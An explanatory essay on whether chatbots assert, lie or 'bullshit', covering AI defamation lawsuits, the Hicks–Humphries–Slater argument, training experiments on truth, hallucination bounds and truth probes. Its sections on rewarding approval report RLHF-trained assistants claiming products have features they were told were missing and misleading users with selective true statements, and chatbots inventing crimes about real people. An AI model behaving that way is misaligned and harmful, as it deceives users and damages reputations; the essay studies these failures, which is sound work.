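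Mark Walters, a radio host, failed to overcome this obstacle. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false account of a lawsuit accusing Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before trial. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) describes the reasoning. The Georgia court considered whether a reasonable reader could have believed the account in the circumstances and whether the journalist actually did. It also had evidence, including an expert's unchallenged testimony, that OpenAI had warned users about errors. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

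The warnings helped OpenAI because they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the output and because they were evidence that the company had not been careless about the truth. The second reason seems more convincing. Marsili's dinner guest who says "I bet" hedges one claim, and the listeners know which one. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to an answer about the capital of Australia and to an invented crime, so it doesn't help the reader decide which answer to doubt. If the notice turned every answer into a guess, the chatbot would be little use for finding things out. The Munich court gave Google a similar reply.

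In Delaware, Google also relied on warnings, but at an earlier stage of the case. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, in which Google's AI tools attributed invented sexual assaults, a criminal record and other misconduct to him. On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. She could not assess the warnings, because there was no evidence yet of their wording, how prominent they were or whether the people who read the outputs had seen them. Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't decide whether it can.

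Starbuck says that he alerted Google to false outputs about him on X in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to the company twice in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. This could overcome the difficulty that defeated Walters. If the letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, somebody at Google would have known about them while the system kept producing them. Google would then look more like a newspaper that reprints a story after learning it is false.

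Starbuck's other evidence of malice came from the chatbot, which he said had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. It also gave a figure of 2,843,917 for the users who had received false statements about him. Google replied that Starbuck couldn't describe the system as habitually unreliable and then ask the court to believe it here, and suggested that leading prompts had produced the remark about bias. The judge called the theory sensational but wouldn't rule out, without further evidence, that the system could examine its own design and had reported it accurately.

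The chatbot's remarks are weak evidence. It would have needed access to Google's records to give the correct number of users, and information about its developers' decisions to know about a deliberate bias. Without such access, it could produce a precise figure and a confession the same way it produced the invented crimes. Starbuck's argument also fits badly with the proxy view. If whatever the chatbot produces is Google's own statement, then Google has confessed, which nobody would conclude from a remark that a user got out of a chatbot. Starbuck needs the chatbot to be more like an insider who knows what the company did and reveals it.

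The case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped his earlier suit over similar claims by a Meta chatbot, so that suit won't provide a precedent.

### Liability and assertion

A company can be legally responsible for a statement it did not make. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and the law could make companies pay for their chatbots' falsehoods on the same principle. The Munich court went further by calling the overview Google's own statement. But it based this on how readers would understand the text and who controlled the system, and it accepted that the opinion expressed no one's conviction. Someone who thinks that assertion requires belief could agree with the injunction and still hold that nobody had asserted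 anything.

The judgment fits Marsili's definition of assertion better. Google faced sanctions because the claims were false. It also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, much as a speaker has to answer "How do you know?" And a text that begins with "Yes" presents its content as true. But Marsili's speaker takes on these burdens by speaking, whereas the court imposed them on a company that denied having taken them on. On Brandom's approach this may not matter much, because a court's decision is an especially forceful way of treating somebody as committed.

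But rules of liability also serve purposes unrelated to who is speaking. Google could lose a case in Munich over a false sentence about a public figure, because an injunction there doesn't require fault, and win a case over the same sentence in Delaware, where somebody must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true. If Google asserted the sentence, it did so in both places. The outcomes would differ because the two legal systems balance reputation and free speech differently.

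These cases also don't show that the chatbot asserts nothing. A chatbot isn't a legal person, so no claimant could have sued it. A spokeswoman and her employer can both be responsible for the same statement, and the courts didn't need to decide whether the overview was the system's statement as well as Google's. Changes in the law could make the company harder to distinguish from the machine. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials proposed in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm made a false statement through its own AI system, there might be no human officer whose knowledge or recklessness anyone could prove.

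Courts also see only a small and unusual part of what chatbots produce. The claimants in these cases had lost money, had suffered damage to their reputations, or were protecting consumers from misleading advertising. Someone who reads that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934, usually has no reason to sue and nobody to sue, so no court will decide whether the company told that reader something false.

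## Whether training to predict text leaves a model indifferent to truth

A chatbot may give the wrong opening year for a bridge because nothing in the process that produced the answer took account of the actual date. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces all its output this way, including its correct answers. They call this output "bullshit", a word that Harry Frankfurt had made into a technical term in philosophy.

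### The bullshit argument

A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores it. Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's "intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). In an example from Fisher (2024), a politician tells a town's residents that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Even if the remark is true, it is bullshit, because the politician would have made it either way.

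Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters hide what they are up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make this optional. "Hard" bullshit comes with an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as if she has. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
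2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce convincing text rather than true text.
4. So in both cases it is indifferent to whether its outputs are true.

They think it may also produce the hard kind, because if its function of imitating human speech counts as an intention, it is trying to pass for someone with something to say.

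Step 2 proves little by itself. A rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, and the three philosophers agree that calling it a bullshitter would be absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. Fisher doubts that this is enough. If the system has no mental states, it may not be a speaker, just as the wind in the trees isn't saying "shhh". Something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that Frankfurt's project was a moral one, and a moral charge is hard to bring against a machine that may have no attitudes.

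Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention mental states. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question with a claim whose truth it has not assessed in any way. By this definition, a model that freely generates one word after another is bullshitting, but a model that checks its answer against an outside source is not. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers. A month later, its answer to the same prompt was that there was no record of such an incident. Other users could still get it to invent the story, so ChatGPT had probably not acquired a dependable check, but Fisher takes the second answer to show what such a check would achieve.

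Under this definition, a system avoids bullshitting if it takes some account of truth, and Fisher says this holds even if its sources are bad and its answer is false. A chatbot that checked every medical claim against a single quack's website would therefore not be bullshitting by this definition, though its users would be no better off. The definition also assumes that free generation involves no assessment of truth, on the grounds that the program only calculates which word is likely to come next. But that calculation might include something that works like an assessment of what is true.

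In *Output first*, Wyatt sets out a different objection to the bullshit argument, made by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. They point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They prefer to apply the word "bullshit" to outputs with flaws such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness, rather than to the process that produces them. Building on this, Wyatt defines an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, a chatbot's list of five articles that don't exist is bullshit, but a comment that finds a real flaw in a philosopher's draft is not.

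This sorts good answers from bad ones in a way users would recognise, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit. But it does so by setting aside their more interesting claim, that a chatbot's correct answer might be correct only by accident. Whether that is so depends on step 3.

### Why the objective does not settle the matter

"Designed to" can refer to what engineers wanted, what a company advertises or what training rewards. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely mostly on the last. Pretraining rewards predicting the next token accurately, so they conclude that the model's aim, if it has one, is to produce likely text.

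This comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, because a system can learn many things to meet an objective that doesn't include them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) cites Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Nobody showed it a board, but it developed an internal representation of the board, presumably because knowing where the pieces are makes it easier to tell which moves are legal. Someone who looked only at the objective might have said that the model was designed to produce convincing lists of moves and had nothing to do with the state of any game.

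Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants and did not select directly for truth. People still came to care whether their beliefs are accurate, because those who knew where the river was did better than those who didn't.

These examples show only that step 3 doesn't follow from the objective alone. They don't show that language models represent what is true, and a model that did might still produce something else. Hicks, Humphries and Slater partly anticipate this. They accept that true sentences are often more likely continuations than false ones, so a chatbot may be right more often than chance. They reply that human bullshitters are often right too, since a bit of truth makes a story more convincing. But a politician's flattery has almost no connection with the facts about the town, whereas the connection between likely text and true text could be anything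 from very loose to very tight, depending on what is in the training text.

### When likely text is true text

Suppose that a bridge opened in 1934, and that six of ten web pages give that year. The other four mistakenly give 1932, 1933, 1935 and 1943. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give 1934 a probability of 60% and each wrong year 10%. If it always picks the most likely year, it will always be right, even though 40% of the pages are wrong. This works because independent sources tend to make different mistakes, while there is only one right answer for them to agree on.

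Knowing one fact also helps a model predict text about others. If the bridge opened in 1934, a newspaper of 1984 may report its fiftieth anniversary, and a biography of the mayor who cut the ribbon will place her in office in 1934. A model that has learned the correct date will do slightly better at predicting all of this text. Learning a wrong date from a typing error on one web page doesn't help it predict any other text.

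Both advantages disappear if the mistakes are systematic. If seven of the ten pages copy the wrong year, "1932", from the same guidebook, that year becomes the more likely continuation. A popular myth is worse than a copied error because people who believe it also write about its details and supposed consequences, which predict one another just as truths do. Many astrological claims, for example, fit together. A model can learn to predict such text without becoming less accurate about what comes next, and it may then give a believer's answer when a question is worded as a believer would word it.

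In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, and found that the models of the time often repeated the popular mistake. This showed that a model could get better at imitating human text without getting better at avoiding human errors. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since added much more post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training has reduced such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

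In real text, the correct answer is usually more common than any one mistake, appears in more careful writing, and fits with more of the surrounding text. So the success of models trained on real text can't show whether learning to predict text would favour truth if the true and false answers were equally common and looked alike.

### Training on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution in English and once with an incorrect one. The two versions have the same format and frequency, so a model that only reproduces frequencies should favour neither.

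Krestnikov varied the kind of mistake in the false solutions. In one condition, a program inserted a random error into each solution, so knowing the mistake in one problem didn't help predict the mistake in the next. In the other, the program applied the same wrong rule, such as an incorrect way to factor, to every problem of a given type.

#### Measuring the preference

Researchers often test whether a model favors correct solutions by checking whether it gives the correct one a higher probability than a single false one. Krestnikov shows that such pairwise tests can indicate a preference where there is none. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and ten possible wrong ones, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong answer. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong answer it is compared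 with, although the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov's alternative is to add up all the wrong answers that the error program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

For the imaginary model, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only matches the training frequencies will get 50% no matter how many forms the errors can take, so a score reliably above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer.

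With random errors, the largest of the original models, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the particular error in the corpus, these models assigned it 77.6%, and it won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons. The real advantage over chance was therefore 9 percentage points, where the usual measures would have given 28 or 37.

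With a single consistent false rule, there was no preference for the truth at any size:

| Parameters | Share on the correct solution, random errors | Share on the correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The figures below 50% don't mean that the models preferred falsehood. The smallest models assign much of their probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no false rule, the smallest model gave only 64.1% to the correct answers, while the largest gave 99.7%. In the last column, the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov used only problems whose solutions were equally long, those figures rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

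A second corpus, on which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave nearly the same result. At 86 million parameters, the models preferred the correct answer in 59.4% of pairs when the errors were random and in 50.1% when the errors followed a consistent rule. On this corpus, the preference for correct answers over random errors was already present at 12 million parameters. When false solutions that followed a consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at four to one they preferred it in 90%. The usual objection does not apply to this pairwise result, because a consistent rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

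#### What makes an error easy to learn

Krestnikov first suspected that models favor truth because it is simpler. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and one correct method takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If this explained the results, models should favor the correct answer more when the false rule is more complicated. In one experiment, the false rule added a number from a table to a product, and the table held 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. For models with 86 million parameters, the share on the correct answer did not rise as the table grew, but went from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than an explanation of its results, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

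The first figure is also an exception to the main finding. A table with one amount is a single consistent rule, yet the correct answer did better than 50% against it. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has not tested any explanation of why that should matter.

The result did change when the model could predict which mistake was coming. In a further experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined which of several wrong answers the false solution would contain. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this connection, and their share on the correct answer fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with between 54% and 57% when the errors were unpredictable. In a model of 474 million parameters, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the probability it shared with the wrong answer that the digit selected.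 So the models may have become less confident about the arithmetic, but they hadn't simply adopted the false system.

These results fit the bridge example. Training to predict text works against unpredictable mistakes because they are unpredictable rather than because they are mistakes. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Given pairs of original and altered paragraphs, these models picked the original 46% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

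#### How far the results extend

Krestnikov found the same contrast between unpredictable errors and a consistent false rule in models from 86 million to 3 billion parameters, so there is no sign that size alone makes models filter out consistent falsehoods. But nobody has repeated the test at the scale of current chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. DeepSeek-V3, a widely used open model of 2025, has about 600 billion parameters, roughly 200 times as many as Krestnikov's largest models and 7,000 times as many as the 86-million-parameter ones.

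The difference in the data probably matters more. Nothing in Krestnikov's corpus contradicts the false rule for factoring. In writing from the wider world, somebody who factored that way would get the wrong answer to an engineering problem, a reader would complain, and a textbook would warn against the mistake. Such text would make the false rule a worse predictor. A falsehood is hard to keep consistent across many subjects, because it has to agree with everything that the truth affects. Claims that have little bearing on other subjects, such as a saint's legendary birthplace, are easier to keep consistent.

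The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one Hicks, Humphries and Slater make, namely that the training objective does not itself favour truth. If a large model trained on real text still favours true answers, it does so because of how truth shows up in that text. This does connect its answers to the facts, but the connection can fail wherever many people have made the same mistake.

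### Facts that appear only once

A different problem arises when the text contains hardly any information about a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

One might blame bad training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can be expected to make such errors even if every statement in its training text is true. The proof starts from an easier task. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones and asks which are valid. A language model can serve as a judge here: one counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that generates only true statements would have to be good at this task,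 because it would have to give high probability to the true ones and little to the false ones. Conversely, if no judge could tell the two apart, the model will generate falsehoods. In symbols,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, plus the option of answering "I don't know". If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no judge can do better than chance on it. The misclassification rate is then about one half, and the formula implies that nearly every date the model gives for such people will be wrong.

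To estimate how often such cases arise, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has caught only once, she can expect about one in five of her next catches to be a species new to her. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a training text is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that the text left out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, first connected this estimate with hallucination, and the 2025 paper extends the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know".

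For birthdays, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose fact appears only once. Take s to be 20% and δ to be zero. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point together, so the model must get at least 19% of its answers wrong. With only a million examples they come to about 12 points, and the guarantee drops to 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model need not do much worse than s, so the estimate is close to the best possible one.

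#### Why the model does not stay silent

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors. The formula allows for this through δ, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to responses it rates above a certain threshold and the frequency of those responses in the training text. People who write about a birthday generally give a date, so a model that kept producing "I don't know" there would predict the training text badly. If the probability and the frequency differ, the developers could lower the model's average loss just by scaling those probabilities. Training that works well should therefore leave δ small, and a model with a small δ has to guess.

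So hallucination is not inevitable for every system. One could build a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know", and it would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that language models can avoid hallucinating too, by abstaining when they are uncertain. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining because they match the training text closely.

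The bound also concerns facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. *Innovation* (2026), which examines the original result by Kalai and Vempala, explains that the bound assumes every unseen statement is about as likely to be a fact as any other, given the training text. That assumption doesn't hold for much of what people ask a chatbot. For example, a model that has learned to add may correctly give the sum of two six-digit numbers even if it has never seen that sum. *Innovation* also notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative if the training text is too large compared with the number of statements it leaves out, and that Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to avoid this. The bound is therefore a better guide to errors about birthdays, dissertation titles and minor court cases than to hallucination in general.

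The bullshit argument describes pretraining most accurately when the facts are obscure. Asked for an unknown person's birthday, the model produces a date because a date is the likely continuation, and the true date has no influence on which one it produces. But the same model seldom gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text contains it many times. Calling the model indifferent to truth in general hides this difference in reliability, which a user would most want to know about.

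The bound also doesn't depend on the model being indifferent to truth. Suppose a historian who cares about the truth has to write continuations that readers can't distinguish from real local newspapers. She would have to make up birthdays for people she had never heard of, because the task gives her no credit for leaving a blank.

### Rewarding approval

Post-training is partly meant to make a model more truthful. One stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards the responses people prefer, and its effect on truthfulness depends largely on what the raters can notice.

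A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that a model's best guess is right with probability c, and that a rater who sees a false answer recognises it as false with probability d. If raters approve of everything they don't recognise as false, they will approve of the guess with probability

1 − (1 − c) × d

Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer can either guess, and be right 20% of the time, or say "I don't know", which raters approve of half the time. Suppose also that raters approve of any guess they don't recognise as false. If they spot 25% of the falsehoods, they will approve of 80% of the guesses, so training on their approval will favour bluffing. If they spot 90%, they will approve of only 28%, and training will favour admitting ignorance. Because raters are likely to spot more falsehoods about well-known subjects, the same procedure can make a model more honest about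 those subjects and less honest about obscure ones.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which users could notice almost nothing. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant may have information about the feature, but the customer can see only the price. The researchers compared two small models from the company Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. They gave the assistant different information about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature. For Llama-3-8b, the results were:

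| What the assistant was told | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model still made the claim more often when it was true, but the difference was much smaller. Liang and colleagues found that the association between what the model had been told and what it claimed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

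#### The Bullshit Index

A model might make more false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To separate this from indifference, Liang and colleagues devised a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its explicit claim that the statement is true or false. They measured belief by asking the model a separate multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to the relevant answer. An honest model's claims follow its beliefs, so r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs but reverse them, so r is near −1 and the index is still near 0. An index near 1 means that the claims are largely unrelated to the beliefs. This is close to Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters, provided that the multiple-choice answer is a fair measure of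 belief.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285, more than a quarter of the scale. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the facts, not much more confused about them. In a single conversation, an assistant that knows the product lacks the feature and claims the opposite looks like it is lying. But a salesman who answers yes to every question will sometimes say what he knows to be false and sometimes what he knows to be true, and over many conversations his answers show indifference to the truth rather than a policy of deceiving people.

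The training also made the assistant worse at helping people choose. More than 80% of its responses now received the top satisfaction rating, but it did far more of what Liang and colleagues call paltering. This means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also harmed users' decisions nearly twice as much after RLHF as before.

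These figures come from a situation that the researchers chose because pleasing users conflicted with informing them. Across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, the frequency of the four kinds of bullshit they looked for rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points. Another AI model classified the responses. It mostly agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed with each other so little that the categories must be fairly vague. Both models in the RLHF comparison were small and old by the standards of 2026, and a commercial developer would combine satisfaction ratings with other kinds of training. The experiment shows what rewarding approval can do, but it doesn't measure the effect on any current chatbot.

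#### Whether approval leaves truth out entirely

DeVilling (2025) argues more broadly in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF makes a model structurally indifferent to truth, because human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". One example is a chatbot that told a user it was 3.47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time.

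DeVilling's claim goes too far because it assumes that d, in the calculation above, is always zero. It was close to zero in Liang and colleagues' shop, but raters who know that the earth is round will mark down an answer that says it is flat, however politely. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations. Liang and colleagues' remedy suggests that the problem is what raters can see. They report that misalignment fell drastically when the feedback came after a simulation of how the interaction turned out. A customer who has found out that the television doesn't have the feature is less likely to give the assistant five stars.

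DeVilling is more convincing about how confident a model sounds. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Even a well-calibrated model may not convey its confidence to the user. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a reader can't tell that 15 are likely to be wrong. If raters prefer unhedged answers, RLHF will reward this wording even when the model's probabilities provide enough information for a warning.

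### Rewarding correct answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the rater with a program that checks the answer. Polish and charm then add nothing to the reward. In the calculation above, d becomes 1, and the model is rewarded only for correct answers.

This weakens step 3 of the bullshit argument more than anything about pretraining does. Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote about systems whose designers, in their view, wanted convincing text. If developers reward a proof because it is valid and reject an equally elegant but invalid one, it is no longer accurate to say they designed the model to be convincing rather than correct. Gunkel and Coghlan's objection applies most clearly to models trained this way.

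The letter-counting test shows the kind of behaviour such a reward would favour. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the task, and they did not test the effect of the reward. But a checker that accepts only "1" will favour spelling the word out, whereas a rater who doesn't count the letters may rate "2" just as highly.

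Checkable rewards also have limits. A checker usually examines the final answer and not the reasoning, so a model can be rewarded for reaching a correct answer by a bad argument. A program can pass its tests and still fail to do what the user wanted. Most importantly, such checks are much easier to build for algebra than for history or medical advice. A model might carry the habit of checking its work over from algebra to history, or it might learn to be careful only where its answers are likely to be checked. The experiments by Krestnikov, Kalai and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues don't test which of these happens.

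Rewarding correct answers does not stop a model from guessing either, since most such schemes give "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. A model trained this way will guess even when it has only a 1% chance of being right, because not answering has no chance of being scored as correct. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, says that this kind of post-training destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models and attributes this to both next-word prediction and evaluations that count only correct answers.

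A model that guesses for this reason is not indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, because it gains only when the guess is true. It is more like a student who wants to be right and answers every exam question because there is no penalty for wrong answers, though a reader still can't tell which answers the student knew.

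## Whether a model's words follow what it represents as true

Three students write on a history test that a bridge opened in 1932, but it opened in 1934. Priya misremembers the date. Tom remembers it correctly but wants to annoy the teacher. Clara has no idea and guesses. On the belief account of assertion, Priya's answer is sincere, Tom's is a lie, and Clara's expresses no belief about the year because she has none. The teacher cannot tell which is which from the answers alone, since all three are the same.

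A chatbot's false answer could have arisen in any of these ways. On the belief account, a chatbot can be sincere only if it has an internal state that its words express, and it can lie only if its words go against such a state. Asking the chatbot what it believes doesn't establish whether it has such a state or whether its words match it, because the reply is more output of the same kind. The Bullshit Index has this weakness because it relies on multiple-choice answers.

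In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why bets reveal what people believe but don't work for language models. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking there for a representation of truth.

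### How a probe for truth works

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A probe is a small separate program that tries to tell from these numbers alone whether the sentence is true. Researchers typically build and test one as follows:

1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador".
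2. They run the model on each statement and record the numbers at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. They find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They try the probe on new statements, ideally about a different subject.
5. They alter the model's numbers in the direction the probe has found and check whether the output changes.

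Suppose a model produced only two numbers for each statement, (3, 1) for "Canberra is Australia's capital" and (1, 2) for "Sydney is Australia's capital". With weights of 1 and −1, the weighted sums are 2 and −1, so a cut-off at zero separates the true statement from the false one.

A probe can pass the test in step 4 without detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the test statements have to be uncontroversial, so the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. The probe could be detecting either of these properties instead. An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell correctly classified more than 80% of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

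A probe might also pick up on wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for this by predicting the same property from the text without using the model. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the locations of places in New York City from the activity of two Llama 2 models. The probes explained 22% of the variation in location for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one, but the spelling of the place names alone explained 33%. By contrast, wording alone gives results close to chance on most truth datasets, and truth probes mostly transfer to new data better than predictions from wording do. So wording doesn't explain most of their success, but the probes might still be detecting what is widely believed rather than what is true.

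Even if a probe does read truth, the model may never use that information, so Step 5 tests whether it does. Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: it is accurate on questions the model ought to get right, it is coherent, so that rewording or negating a sentence has the effect it should, it works the same way across subjects, and the model uses it to produce its output.

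### Statements the model knows nothing about

Clara's guess shows why a probe that can only label statements true or false can mislead. It will attribute an opinion to a model even when the model has none. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a probe with a third label, "neither". They used thousands of statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" statements, they invented names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

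The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Older two-way probes, even with a method for flagging uncertain cases, often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. The new probe, which examines every token rather than just the last, separated the three categories better and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for truth and falsehood were close to unrelated rather than opposite, averaging 1.93 on a measure where 1 means exact opposites and 2 means unrelated.

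Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the models used this information by altering a model's activity just before the word that decides whether a statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for the simplest older probe. But another older probe scored 0.41 even though it transferred poorly to other subjects, so a direction found by a probe can influence a model's output without being a general representation of truth.

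The third signal is harder to interpret. "Staakess" and "Marbate" look odd, so the signal might mark unfamiliar words rather than ignorance of where the city is. Real but obscure towns would make a better test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest looking for more natural examples. If the signal does mark ignorance, it would help identify guesses. A model that gave a stranger's birthday while in the "neither" state would be, like Clara, neither sincere nor lying.

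### Familiar facts in unfamiliar words

Somebody who believes that Paris is in France still believes it when they read the claim with a spelling mistake. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' representations of truth are equally robust. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. For ten models, they then measured how well two kinds of probe, and a method based on the model's own true-or-false answers, could separate true statements from false ones.

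For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, all three methods started with scores of 0.96 or higher on simple statements. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores fell as the wording became less like the text that models usually see. They fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test, so a model can get a question right without having a robust representation of the answer.

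Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so they attribute the drop in performance to the model's representations rather than to the probes. Negation did little harm under this procedure, which suggests that the failure of Azaria and Mitchell's probe was largely due to the probe itself.

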